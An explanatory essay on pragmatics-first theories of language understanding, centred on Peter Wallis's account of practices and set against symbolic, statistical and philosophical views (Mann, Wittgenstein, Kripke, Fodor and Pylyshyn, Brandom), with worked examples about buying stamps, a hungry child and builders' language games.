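# Pragmatics-first accounts of language understanding

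## What it could mean to understand a sentence

Pragmatics-first accounts of language understanding hold that a hearer relies mainly on knowing how interactions such as buying something in a shop usually run, and on recognising which one is under way. Knowing what individual words refer to comes later and grows out of that skill. On the more familiar view, a hearer first decodes a sentence into a statement about things in the world, then works out what to do about it. Peter Wallis, who has worked on conversational programs since about 2000, has argued for a pragmatics-first account in a series of papers since 2021. He thinks it also explains what large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text.

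A few terms recur in the debate. Syntax is the way words combine into sentences; it makes "Do you sell stamps?" a question and "Stamps you sell do" a jumble. Semantics is what words and sentences mean by themselves. Pragmatics is what people do with them in context: across a shop counter, that question usually amounts to a request to buy. Reference is the relation between an expression and whatever it picks out, as "stamps" picks out stamps. Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it is about. Computers make grounding a problem, because a program can move the string "stamp" around forever without any contact with a stamp. (Researchers on dialogue also speak of "grounding" when two people check that they have understood each other. That is establishing common ground, a separate matter.)

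Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, doubts that reference is the simple part of understanding a sentence. If "cat" refers to the set of all cats, does the set include big cats and dead cats? English speakers manage with a meaning that is good enough for the occasion, and Wallis asks how a mind that only manipulates symbols would calculate "good enough".

### An exchange about stamps

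*An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding* (Wallis, 2022) gives the example of someone in a British corner shop who asks, "Do you sell stamps?" The person behind the counter replies, "First or second class?", referring to the two speeds of British letter post.

The reply does not literally answer the question, yet nobody in the shop finds it odd. The customer now knows that the shop sells stamps, that the clerk is ready to sell some, and that the next step is to choose, although the clerk stated none of this. Merritt (1976), in *On questions following questions in service encounters*, found that servers in American service encounters often responded to customers' questions with another question, and she linked the pattern to whether the server took the customer to want information or service.

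### Symbolic models

A symbolic model turns a sentence into a formal expression whose symbols stand for things. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) quotes a standard textbook that describes the aim as computing "some representation of the information that can be used for later inference".

Given "Do you sell stamps?", the program first parses the sentence as a yes/no question with "you" as subject, "sell" as verb and "stamps" as object. It then builds a logical form, something like ∃x (stamp(x) ∧ sells(shop, x)), which means "there is an x such that x is a stamp and this shop sells x". The program turns this into a query to the shop's stock database. If the query returns any rows, the program translates the result into English and prints "Yes."

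"Yes" is correct, and no good clerk would stop there. To reach "First or second class?" the program needs some account of what the customer is after. In 1980 Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, supplied one. Their own example is a close cousin of the stamps: a customer asks "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk says "How many do you want?" The clerk, they argue, must have inferred that the customer wants steaks, and then decided to get them. They write such states as formulas, so that B<sub>S</sub>W<sub>A</sub>(P) means "S believes that A wants P", and they add rules for moving from one formula to the next. Applied to the stamps, the clerk's reasoning would go roughly like this:

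1. The customer wants to know whether this shop sells stamps.
2. A person who wants to know whether something is so may well want it to be so.
3. Someone can buy stamps here only if the shop sells them, so the customer probably wants to buy some.
4. The clerk adopts that goal, finds that the sale requires a class and a number, and asks.

None of these steps is a valid deduction. Step 2 could just as easily be wrong (an inspector might hope the shop does *not* sell stamps), so Perrault and Allen use heuristics to raise or lower the rating of each candidate plan. One heuristic lowers the rating of any plan whose effects the speaker does not want. Their program simulated an information clerk at a railway station and handled every example in the paper. They chose the station because its patrons have few goals and keep their exchanges short.

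The customer must also make inferences on hearing the reply. Wallis spells out the chain as a symbolic theorist would describe it: the clerk thinks I want to buy stamps; the clerk has stamps and wants to sell them; to do so, the clerk must know how many and what type; hence the question. In another version, the customer needs no theory of minds and simply imagines being the clerk. A clerk would have reason to ask about classes only if there were stamps to sell, so the answer to the original question must be yes.

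More recent work puts probabilities on this kind of reasoning. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a paper on querying databases in ordinary language, uses rational speech act theory, in which a speaker favours words that single out the intended meaning and cost little effort, and a hearer runs the speaker's choice backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people who come to the counter about stamps want to buy some and 5% only want information. 30% of the buyers open with "Do you sell stamps?" (the rest just ask for what they want), and so do 60% of the information seekers. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for buying and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for information, so a clerk who hears the question should be about 90% sure that the customer wants to buy. The clerk is still reasoning about the speaker's mind, but the conclusion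 is a probability.

### Statistical models

A statistical model starts from text and needs no stock database or rules about wants. It relies on the idea that the words around a word are a good guide to its meaning. For example, "salmon" and "cod" both appear near "swim", "water" and "dinner", and seldom near "democracy". In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) trace this idea to linguists of the 1950s.

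A program can make this exact by counting how often each word occurs within a few words of every other word. Each word's row of counts is its vector. The counts below are from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), as reproduced in the study notes *Vector Semantics (Jurafsky Martin)*. For example, "cherry" occurred near "pie" 442 times.

| | pie | data | computer |
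|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: multiply the counts column by column, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. With counts, which are never negative, it runs from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). For "digital" and "information" it comes to

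(5 × 5 + 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325) / (2371 × 5188) ≈ 0.996

and for "cherry" and "information" to about 0.018. The arithmetic separates fruit from computing without a single fact about either.

Later systems replaced counting with neural networks trained to predict words, which yields shorter vectors that work better on nearly every task. Current networks compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "stamps" has a different vector in "she stamps her foot" than in "do you sell stamps".

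Such a system also uses prediction to reply in conversation. Given a shop scene that ends with "Do you sell stamps?", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. If its training text included enough scenes in British shops, "First" will get a high probability. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats until "First or second class?" is complete. Nobody programmed in a step for working out what the customer wants. People disagree about whether training produces something equivalent inside the network, which is an empirical question.

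### How developers train a large language model

Large language models are very large statistical models that developers train in two stages. In pre-training, they split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If that token is "First" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's billions of connection weights to lower the penalty, repeating this across the whole corpus.

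A pretrained network is good at continuing text, which isn't the same as answering people. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. Developers change this in post-training. They train the network further on example dialogues in which an assistant carries out instructions, which is called instruction tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ability to interact in chatbot style as the key advance of instruction-tuned models.

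A model's skill in conversation has two possible sources: other people's conversations in the pre-training text, and post-training, in which the model's responses are scored. Only post-training involves anything like a partner who reacts. It's hard to separate the two sources by inspecting the finished network. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that post-training cannot simplify the theory of such a model, because any explanation must then cover the post-training regime as well as the connection weights.

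### Pragmatics-first accounts

On a pragmatics-first account, the two people in the shop can rely on their experience of buying things over a counter, and neither needs a theory of the other. They know that someone asks for the goods, the seller settles which kind and how many, and the customer pays. A practice is a recognisable sequence like this one, with a beginning, a middle and an end, that members of a community share. "Do you sell stamps?" is a normal way to open the practice of buying stamps, and "First or second class?" is a normal next move. The customer recognises the move and says "First, please" without having to derive that the shop sells stamps, although this follows from the seller's question.

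The idea owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined builders whose whole language consists of calls for building stones. *LLMs and the Human Condition* (Wallis, 2024) turns it into a proposal about learning: people pick up regularities in which actions lead to which opportunities, and predict a partner's next move by remembering how the practice went before. Wallis accepts that adults refer to things and reason about them, and he calls thinking in terms of things an incredibly powerful tool. But he argues that language use comes first, and that children acquire this tool through it. He holds that large language models "do" language without understanding it, because what they have captured is practices.

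Wallis used the phrase "pragmatics first" for his model in 2024, but it was already current among people who study animal communication and the evolution of language, one of whom his paper cites. Bar-On (2021), in *How to do things with nonwords*, describes their programme, which is to look for the origins of language in how animals use signals in context and leave grammar for later. She finds two ideas of pragmatics under this label. The thin one, which she calls Carnapian after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, covers any use of context to interpret a signal, so bee dances qualify. The demanding one comes from Paul Grice, for whom a speaker means something by intending the hearer to recognise that very intention. This makes mind reading the foundation of communication. Wallis wants to do without mind reading, so two people can both put pragmatics first and still disagree about what communication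 rests on.

Three other kinds of account are related. On usage-based accounts, which Beuls and Van Eecke defend, children learn language from meaningful exchanges with their caregivers, by working out what the other person intends (intention reading) and generalising across occasions (pattern finding). Enactive accounts, which Wallis favours, treat thinking as primarily skilled interaction with an environment, without inner representations of it. Interactive accounts start from the mechanisms of conversation. *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) builds on one of these, Stephen Levinson's "interaction engine" hypothesis, according to which turn-taking, joint attention and the repair of misunderstandings evolved before spoken language.

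### Where the accounts come apart

| Account | What the learner acquires | From what data | What counts as failing to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A grammar, symbols that stand for things, rules of inference about the world and other minds | Mostly knowledge that experts write down by hand | A wrong formula, or a missing fact or inference |
| Statistical | Vectors, and the weights that turn a context into a prediction | Very large amounts of text | A low probability for what people would actually say next |
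| Pragmatics-first | Practices, and the skill of recognising which one is in progress | Taking part in interactions and imitating others | A next move that does not fit, which leaves the other person puzzled or annoyed |

A visitor to Britain from a country with a single class of letter post may speak good English and still think of trains when a clerk selling stamps asks, "First or second class?" A symbolic theorist would say that she lacks a fact, which one sentence could supply. Someone who models language statistically would say that she has met too little text of the right kind. On a pragmatics-first account, she doesn't know how people buy stamps in Britain, but she does know how people buy things in shops, and that may be enough. She can tell that the clerk wants a choice, say "first", pay, and leave with stamps that work.

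A customer asks for a stamp, and the clerk replies, "First or second class?" The customer doesn't know what "first class" refers to, but she can more or less carry the exchange through. Whether she has understood the question depends on which of these abilities understanding requires. *On General Language Understanding* draws a related distinction between understanding as a symptom of some inner state and understanding as a signal by which a person takes on a commitment. The clerk's reply is a signal in this sense, because anyone who asks that question and then refuses to sell a stamp would be expected to explain why.

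It is harder to tell whether practices replace the chain of inferences or only save people from repeating it. Builders of symbolic systems have suggested storing ready-made interpretations for common phrasings. A regular customer who had stored an inference would behave at the counter like one who had learned a practice. They might differ when the clerk says something unusual, such as "The machine's outside", where working out what the clerk means seems to help and remembering earlier purchases may not. Bar-On reports general agreement that Grice's kind of mind reading is too taxing for children under four or five, who already hold quite sophisticated conversations. If that is right, conversation can start without full-blown reasoning about other minds, but this doesn't show what the children use instead.

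## How recognising a practice could replace parsing for meaning

If children hold conversations before they can reason about what other people intend, they must rely on something simpler, which Wallis thinks is memory of how earlier exchanges went. He developed this idea in 2024 using a short dialogue between a hungry child and his mother. In October 2026 he added an account of how words could work for a child who doesn't yet take them to refer to anything.

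### The hungry child

The child says "I'm hungry", and his mother asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework. He says yes and asks what there is to eat. She says she'll read the homework, then asks him for the capital of Brazil. He says Rio de Janeiro, she tells him to think about it, and he answers Brasilia. When he asks whether he can eat now, she says he can have something later and asks for the capital of Venezuela. He gets it right and asks about food again, and she offers him cereal.

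Wallis took the dialogue from the computational linguist William Mann, who explains in a footnote to *Dialogue Games* (1988) that he composed it to illustrate his theory. Wallis mistakenly described it as a transcript of a real conversation. Mann warns that results resting only on invented dialogues are suspect. Several speakers of the dialect found this one natural, so it will do as an illustration, but it can't show how mothers and children actually talk.

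A symbolic program would turn "I'm hungry" into something like hungry(child), and the mother's question into a formula about how well someone did some homework. The two formulas share no term, so comparing them wouldn't help the program work out why she asks. According to Wallis, nothing the mother says relates to the child's words until she promises him something later. That is a slight overstatement, since "Think about it" is a response to "Rio de Janeiro". Still, the child brings up food three times before his mother mentions it, and English speakers follow the conversation without effort.

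His explanation runs like this:

1. The child feels hungry with his mother nearby, which sets off his practice of getting something to eat. Its opening move is to say "I'm hungry".
2. He expects an offer, because offers have usually followed. In the 2022 paper Wallis imagines one such occasion, on which the mother suggests an apple, the child accepts, and he eats it.
3. His mother asks about homework instead. Her question has no place in the practice of getting something to eat, but the child also knows the practice of checking homework, and it fits there.
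4. He now has to choose. He can keep pressing for food, or he can make checking homework his practice in progress, which is Wallis's term for the practice that someone is carrying out at a given moment.
5. To choose, he remembers how each practice played out before.

The child more or less switches, answering the question but then slipping in another request for food. After "I'll let you have something later", he knows from experience what will happen if he doesn't stop nagging.

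Some invented numbers make the last step concrete. Suppose the child remembers ten occasions when he ignored a question about homework and went on asking for food, and two of them ended with food. He also remembers ten when he answered, and nine of those ended with food. Answering looks like the better bet, at 90% against 20%. The clerk in the stamp example also reached a figure of about 90%, but hers was the probability that the customer *wanted* stamps. The child's is the probability that food follows if he answers, and his mother's wants appear nowhere in the calculation. (A child who believed that his mother cared about homework would behave in the same way here, so the dialogue can't tell the two apart.)

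Wallis puts the deliberate part of conversation in step 4. The child decides which practice to go along with, and doesn't agonise over his words. His decision depends mostly on non-linguistic facts, such as his mother having more power than he has.

### Mann's explanation keeps the goals

Mann's own account of the dialogue is a useful contrast, because he also thinks that people rely on conventional patterns of interaction. His "dialogue game" consists of a goal for the initiator, one or more goals for the responder, and a set of conditions that both take for granted during the game. "I'm hungry" is a bid to start a game of seeking permission. The mother refuses the bid by starting another game. Her question about Brazil belongs to a game of testing someone's knowledge, since she presumably knows the answer.

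One of Mann's examples shows why a hearer needs to know which game is being played. Someone asks, "Who is the Secretary of Agriculture now?" In ordinary conversation, "Why do you assume I would know that?" is a fair reply, but a pupil in an oral quiz can't say it. The question is worded the same in both cases, so the assumption that the other person probably knows the answer has to come from the game. Mann argues that nobody could derive this assumption from general principles about actions and speech, which supports the view that hearers store conventions.

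But he explains the conventions in terms of goals. Speakers show their goals as they talk, each new game has to serve the goals that are still open, and people hear a remark that serves none of them as a non sequitur. Wallis once built goals into his conversation programs too, but dropped them from the theory when he concluded that the mechanism worked without them. Wallis compares the two speakers to a pair of gears. When their behaviour doesn't mesh, each tries something else. On this view, goals are useful for talking about behaviour afterwards but play no part in producing it.

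### How a child might learn a practice

Small children learn how to get something to eat without an explanation. Wallis proposes that a child's brain picks up regularities in what actions lead to by unsupervised learning, without anyone labelling the right answers. The world and the human body are consistent enough for patterns to emerge, and the child acquires a stock of practices. When a practice begins, the child can predict that its end will come if the middle follows. If he likes the end and can carry out the middle himself, he can do what looks like rational planning without representing anything in symbols.

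Children learn many of the sequences by copying the people around them, without first working out what each step is for. A practice can therefore reflect more knowledge than the person performing it has, because a whole culture has had time to refine it.

The child can take part in an interaction that is new to him by answering and waiting for the next question, which is nearly all he does during the homework check in the dialogue. Wallis suggests that this is a basic practice, possibly an innate one, that people fall back on when they don't know what is going on. It keeps the child in the interaction long enough to learn how it goes, so he knows what to expect the next time he hears about geography homework.

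A single past episode may be enough to show someone what to do. Wallis gives the case of a diner who forgets his wallet and has to wash dishes to pay for the meal. The next time he can't pay and sees dirty dishes, he remembers the episode and offers to wash up. He needs no general theory of restaurants and payment. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers, notably Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, proposed "scripts", stored outlines of stereotyped situations such as eating in a restaurant. Schank's difficulty was that a program had to turn every story into an abstract description before it could match the story to a script. In the first version of his 2024 paper, Wallis replaces the outlines with something closer to recordings. The agent records what it senses and does. To make a decision, it replays the recordings without acting them out, finds the one that best fits its present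 situation, and checks what happened next.

### "Slab!" without slabs

All this leaves the words themselves unexplained. To explain them, the October 2026 paper goes back to the builders in Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, which he dictated in the 1930s. A builder calls out "slab" or "brick", and his assistant brings a stone of that shape. Children learn the language by being trained, as animals are, with examples, rewards and punishments. Wittgenstein calls such a system a language game and asks his readers to treat it as a complete language. He kept the idea of training in his later work. In *Bring Me an Apple!*, Valeri (2025) points to a group of later remarks on which children learn customs and institutions from adults in the same way.

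In Wallis's version the calls are "slab!" and "block!". The child has to hear that the two sounds differ and connect each with something she can already do, which is to carry one sort of stone or the other. A little reinforcement will teach her this. The builder knows that "slab" refers to slabs, but the child can play her part without knowing it.

Wallis argues that the child needs to detect slabs but not to recognise them. To see the difference, suppose someone connects a telescope to a light-dependent resistor (a component whose resistance changes with the light falling on it) and adds a lamp that comes on when the evening star appears. An observer who knows some astronomy will take the lamp to mean that Venus is up there, but within the device the lamp shows only that light is falling on the resistor. The device is a detector because it reacts to phenomena. A recogniser would map the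 phenomena onto an entity in a model of the world, such as a planet that circles the sun. The child has a detector for slabs in this sense. It involves her hands as much as her eyes, and it picks out stones that she can lift and carry in a certain way.

Wallis leaves out an awkward part of Wittgenstein's description, in which the teacher also points to a stone and says the word, and the child practises saying the right word when the teacher points. This looks a lot like learning what the words refer to. Wittgenstein would resist that conclusion. He notes that people use the same pointing gesture to teach the word for a shape, a numeral and the proper name of one particular stone, so the gesture doesn't determine what sort of word it is. That depends on what people go on to do with the word. Even so, his game isn't the clear case of training without naming that Wallis presents.

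### Predicting the next stone

Suppose the child's brain stores one token each time she carries a block and a different token each time she carries a pyramid. Each token records something she did and refers to nothing outside her. If the builder always makes towers of three blocks with a pyramid on top, her record is block, block, block, pyramid, repeated for each tower. Wallis observes that a Markov model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the last few, could then anticipate the builder's requests.

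He describes this in words, but the probabilities are easy to work out. Over twenty towers the child carries sixty blocks. Another block follows forty of them, and a pyramid follows the other twenty. A model that uses only the last activity therefore gives the pyramid a probability of 20/60, or 1/3, after any block, and its best guess is always another block. A model that uses the last three activities does much better, because three blocks in a row always lead to a pyramid, and any other run of three leads to a block. The last column of the table gives the average penalty per prediction, where the penalty is −ln p, as in the training of language models.

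| Activities the model uses | Probability of a pyramid after the third block | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 1/3 | 0.48 |
| Last two | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Last three | 1 | 0 |

With a memory of three activities, the child reaches for the pyramid before the builder says anything. On Wallis's account, she is doing statistics on her own activities, though the builder may well think she knows what he is building and wants to help him finish it.

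Then one day the builder wants a taller tower, with four blocks under the pyramid. After the third block the child picks up a pyramid, as she always has, and the builder calls "block!" If she still responds to the call, she puts the pyramid down and fetches a block, so the game survives because the builder corrects her. After the fourth block she reaches for a pyramid again. This time she's right, but only by luck, since she goes by her last three activities and would have done the same after a fifth or sixth block. She learns little from the episode, because a pyramid has now followed three blocks in 21 of 22 cases, and she will still expect one with 95% probability.

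A longer memory doesn't solve this problem. If the builder makes towers of both heights equally often and in no particular order, a pyramid followed by three blocks leads to a fourth block half the time and to a pyramid the other half. The child could remember a thousand activities and still guess right only half the time, because the next piece depends on the builder's plan. She might get a clue if, say, he lays a wider base for tall towers and her record includes that. Otherwise she has to wait for the call. The builder could tell an older assistant "four blocks this time".

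In one of Wittgenstein's language games, an assistant who hears the order "Five slabs!" recites the numbers from one to five and picks up a slab at each word. Reciting and picking up are both activities, so a child could learn to combine them in the way that Wallis describes. Wallis mentions a similar case, in which children learn to line up the song "one-two-three" with putting apples in a box. But Wittgenstein remarks that numerals bring an entirely different kind of instrument into the language. An assistant who can count can fill an order for seven slabs the first time she hears it. The main objection to the proposal is that remembered practices may not account for such new combinations.

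Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, applies the same mechanism to a simulated Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner), which finds its way through a maze by completing remembered sequences. The token "Wwex", for example, records that the robot went west when it could have gone west, gone east or eaten. In one remembered sequence, the robot slept, went north, west, north and east, and then ate. When completing the robot's recent activities brings up a sequence that ended in eating, the program favours that path. Wallis says that the robot has no goals, meaning that it has no image-like representation of a future state. That's true of the simulation as he describes it, but the program does give priority to eating, so someone who defines a goal as whatever outcome steers an agent's choices will say that the robot has one.

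### Where the parts come from

Wallis takes the idea of activities from Rodney Brooks, who challenged the assumption that a robot must build a model of its surroundings, plan with the model and then act. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes a robot made of many parallel "activity producers", each of which connects perception directly to action. Brooks's robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices, but they chose very little because the state of the world largely determined what they did. Wallis adds the memory for sequences, which makes it possible to select an activity because of where it led last time.

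It's debatable whether the result still counts as intelligence without representation. A later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks complaining that critics had misread him. He rejected explicit goals and the representations of traditional artificial intelligence, but he allowed partial models of the world. A stored sequence that predicts the next request looks rather like a partial model. Wallis replies that his tokens are causal traces of the agent's own behaviour, and that statements composed of them can't be true or false. Even if he is right, a prediction made from them can be wrong, as the four-block tower shows.

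Wallis takes practice theory from sociology, which treats practices rather than individual decisions as the basic stuff of social life. He calls a society an "ecology of practices" because each practice depends on others. Going to the fridge when hungry works only where people do a weekly shop, which works only where there are supermarkets. The whole arrangement evolved without a designer, and Wallis goes as far as to describe people as the actuators that carry out its roles. His account of conversation doesn't need that sweeping claim, but it does need members of a community to share their practices and to be able to see one another performing them. For example, when someone walks up to a cash machine with a card in her hand, onlookers can be fairly sure that she isn't about to order a coffee.

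Enactivism contributes the idea of direct perception, which Wallis credits to the philosopher Daniel Hutto. Most people who see a man standing at a bus stop see someone catching a bus, without having to reason about his intentions. Wallis describes a sheepdog in a similar way. When a sheep leaves the flock and heads for an open gate, its movement triggers the dog's intercepting behaviour, and the dog only has to let that behaviour run or hold it back. The term "direct perception" only names this ability, and Wallis proposes that it works by matching present events against remembered sequences.

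The developmental story comes from Lev Vygotsky and his colleagues, who founded Soviet psychology about a century ago. Vygotsky held that children's thought has a stage before language and their speech a stage before intellect, and that thought and speech later merge. Wallis identifies thought before language with the completion of remembered activities, and speech before intellect with calls like "slab!" As evidence, he cites an interview by Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria. The researcher showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which of them he could call by the same word. The man denied that different things could share a name. When told that somebody else had found the hammer, saw and hatchet alike, he said that the log belonged with them. When the researcher pointed out that the three were tools, he agreed, but added that even with tools, people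 need wood to build anything.

Wallis concludes that the sight of a hammer calls up the practice of building, not a set of hammer-like objects. The interview supports a narrower claim, that a person can prefer to group things by the work they do together. The man is hardly an example of thought before language, since he speaks fluently, agrees that three of the objects are tools, and gives a good argument for his grouping. He may also have found the question odd, because sorting objects by kind for a stranger who already knows the answer is a practice that people mostly learn at school. This explanation fits a pragmatics-first account fairly well, but it doesn't bear on whether the man's words refer.

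### Thingification

At some point children do learn that words name things, a step Wallis calls "thingification". It depends on adults who assume too much about what a child means. In his example, a little girl, Amara, wakes up and says "duck". Perhaps the sound merely goes with the excitement she felt the last time Grandad took her to the pond. Grandad, who thinks in terms of things and wants, assumes she is asking to see the ducks and takes her there. She might have said "yuk", about her nappy, and still have ended up at the pond. Wallis places this in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a child can manage with an adult's help but not yet alone. Because Grandad always treats her noises as meaning something, they begin to have reliable effects. She discovers only later that "duck" refers to the birds.

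Which things get names depends on what people do. Apples and oranges are the same for counting, because taking them out of a box is the same action, but different for juicing. Wallis says there are separate words for sheep and goats because people can't do everything with a goat that they do with a sheep. This would also explain why languages divide up the world in broadly similar ways, since people everywhere do much the same things.

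Once people treat part of a practice as a thing in its own right, they can do more with it. A bus stop is no longer only part of catching a bus but also an object to put a poster on. People can also introduce things that nobody sees, such as gravity, to explain what they do see. In Wallis's view, beliefs and desires are also things of this kind, which adults learn to talk about in order to explain one another's behaviour. Mind reading of the sort that Perrault and Allen programmed therefore comes late.

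The proposal therefore keeps symbolic reasoning for deliberate thought, such as when Wallis works out whether he can afford a bottle of whisky. He denies only that it operates at every level of thought. But in 2024 he wrote that people decide consciously when they choose between practices, as the hungry child does, and in October 2026 he wrote that conscious thought is symbolic and based on natural language. If both are right, the child who decides to go along with the geography questions is already reasoning in symbols, at exactly the point where the account was not supposed to need them.

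### What the proposal leaves open

A learner also has to work out where one practice stops and the next begins. An adult sees towers in the child's record, but the record is an unbroken stream in which "pyramid, block, block, block" recurs as regularly as "block, block, block, pyramid". A pause or a reward might mark the boundary. Boundaries are harder to find in conversation, because practices overlap. When the mother says "I'll let you have something later" and goes straight on to Venezuela, she deals with two practices in one turn. Mann has an explicit rule for this. One game can sit inside another, and a game stays open until one speaker bids to end it and the other accepts. Wallis offers no such rule, although his hungry child keeps the practice of getting something to eat open throughout the geography test.

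Finding the "best fit" among an agent's memories requires a measure of which details count, because recordings of two breakfasts in the same kitchen differ in almost every detail. Wallis proposes that two situations are the same when they enable the same practices. But the agent consults its memories to find out which practice to expect, so it would already need to know the answer. Detectors can avoid this circularity for stones of a liftable shape. For the homework question, a detector would have to respond to both "Did you do a good job of your geography homework?" and "Show me those fractions", but not to a neighbour asking about homework to make small talk. Wallis says that recognising the practice in progress is no more complex than recognising the words, but he doesn't explain how it's done.

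The learner also has to carry a practice over to new cases, and the proposal involves two different ways of learning. To learn from regularities, the learner pools many occasions and ignores their differences, whereas the diner with the dirty dishes learns from one occasion and keeps its details. A learner could do both, but would then need some way to decide when to do which. Mann avoided part of the problem by leaving topics out of his games, while Wallis's recordings include them. In Mann's approach, a game of testing someone's knowledge is the same whether the subject is capitals or fractions, which helps to explain how people can talk freely about subjects that are new to them.

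In 2022 Wallis wrote that his group could not yet implement remembered episodes on a computer. The simulated Roomba is a step towards this, but the robot starts with its behaviours already in place, so it does not have to learn which stretches of experience make up a single activity.

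## Arguments about reference, new sentences and written text

Even if someone solved these problems and built a learner that recognised practices as well as a child does, some philosophers would still deny that it understood language. They think understanding a sentence requires things that no set of practices can supply, such as words that refer and rules for combining them. Wittgenstein, by contrast, doubted that reference could explain as much as people expect.

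### Wittgenstein on pointing, rules and private words

The view he attacked is that a word gets its meaning when someone attaches it to a thing, for instance by pointing and saying the name. As the builders' game showed, a pointing gesture doesn't settle what sort of word it teaches. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, Wittgenstein adds that naming the sort of word may not help either. A teacher who points at two nuts can say that this *number* is called "two", but that helps only a pupil who knows what people do with numbers. The argument comes to this:

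1. Any act of pointing fits many different meanings.
2. To choose among them, the learner must know what sort of word the teacher is introducing, and so how people use words of that sort.
3. Pointing can therefore teach names only to someone who already takes part in some uses of language.

The second step is the weak one, because something other than practices might narrow the choice. A child might be born with a tendency to hear a new word as the name of a kind of object. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher and the best-known defender of symbols in the mind, went further and argued that children need an inner language to learn their first outer one. Wittgenstein had already considered and rejected that idea. Wittgenstein's argument defeats the theory that pointing is enough, but it doesn't show that practices supply what pointing lacks.

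The argument about rules does more damage. A pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does well up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. All his teacher's examples were below 1000, so they fit what he did. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), gave the problem a sharper form with an invented operation called "quus":

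x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If someone has only ever done sums with numbers below 57, her past answers don't show whether she meant plus or quus, a function that matches plus for those numbers and otherwise gives 5. So they don't settle whether she should answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57. A rule in her head wouldn't settle it either, because she could interpret the rule in more than one way. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about her alone makes one answer right. On this view, other people count her as adding when her answers agree with theirs, and correct her when they don't.

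This is a problem for reference, because nothing in the past use of "slab" fixes whether the word refers to slabs or to slabs-until-2030. A community's past behaviour doesn't settle the rule either, since the community has added only finitely many numbers and could have been following a rule like quus. Remembered sequences have the same problem. The builder's young assistant can expect a pyramid and be wrong about what comes next, but nothing in her record of activities makes it a *mistake* to pick one up. That requires someone who objects. In Wallis's account, correction mainly keeps the game going, whereas for Kripke there is no right or wrong without it.

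Wittgenstein's third argument concerns a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else can observe. A word has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to. The diarist has only his memory of the sensation to check against, so whatever seems right to him will be right, and "S" means nothing. Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

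A. J. Ayer objected to the private language argument in 1954 on the grounds that every check ends in somebody recognising something, so a person who can trust his eyes when he looks up a word can also trust his memory of a sensation. The usual reply is that other people can correct him about the word but not about the sensation. Applied to pragmatics-first accounts, the private language argument implies that the tokens in a child's private record have no meaning. Wallis can accept this, since he denies that these tokens are true or false, but it means that the child's words get their meaning from the exchanges in which other people respond to them.

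### The problem of new sentences

"Don't sell my brother any more stamps until he's paid for the last lot." A clerk would understand this at once, although she has probably never heard it and there is no practice of saying it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that only one kind of theory explains such cases. Their target was neural networks, but the argument applies equally to remembered practices:

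1. People can understand endlessly many new sentences.
2. Their abilities also come in families. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without being able to understand "The girl loves John".
3. Both facts follow if words have stable meanings and people combine them by rules.
4. Neither fact follows if people store whole exchanges, because a tourist can memorise "Where is the station?" from a phrase book without being able to say anything else.
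5. So understanding depends on stable parts and rules.

Wallis hasn't answered this argument directly. He comes closest when he discusses chess in *LLMs and the ZPD*. An OpenAI language model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, can play quite well when given a game's moves as text, and Wallis suggests that it completes the performance of a good game without thinking about pieces. As evidence, he says that in the opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, "Nf3" and "Nc6" concern the same physical piece at different times, which nobody could tell from the tokens.

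The two knights are different pieces. White's goes to f3 and Black's goes to c6, and the order of the moves shows which is which. Confusing them matters because whether a move is legal depends on what stands where, and most games soon reach a position that no recorded game contains. A player who could only replay old games could not continue from there. A model that keeps making sensible moves must have learned something that carries over to new positions, and the phrase "completing a performance" doesn't explain what that is. Language models do the same with sentences, so a system can cope with novelty even if nobody wrote a grammar into it. Whether training produces reusable parts inside the network is a question for experiments.

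### Brandom on inference

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has worked out the most detailed theory that puts practice first and still gives sentences precise contents. He starts from the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and the other people present keep score of who is committed to what, and with what entitlement. If a shop clerk says "There are first-class stamps in the drawer", she also commits herself to there being stamps in the shop. A customer may ask how she knows, and may repeat the claim on her authority. The sentence's meaning is its role in this practice, including what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out.

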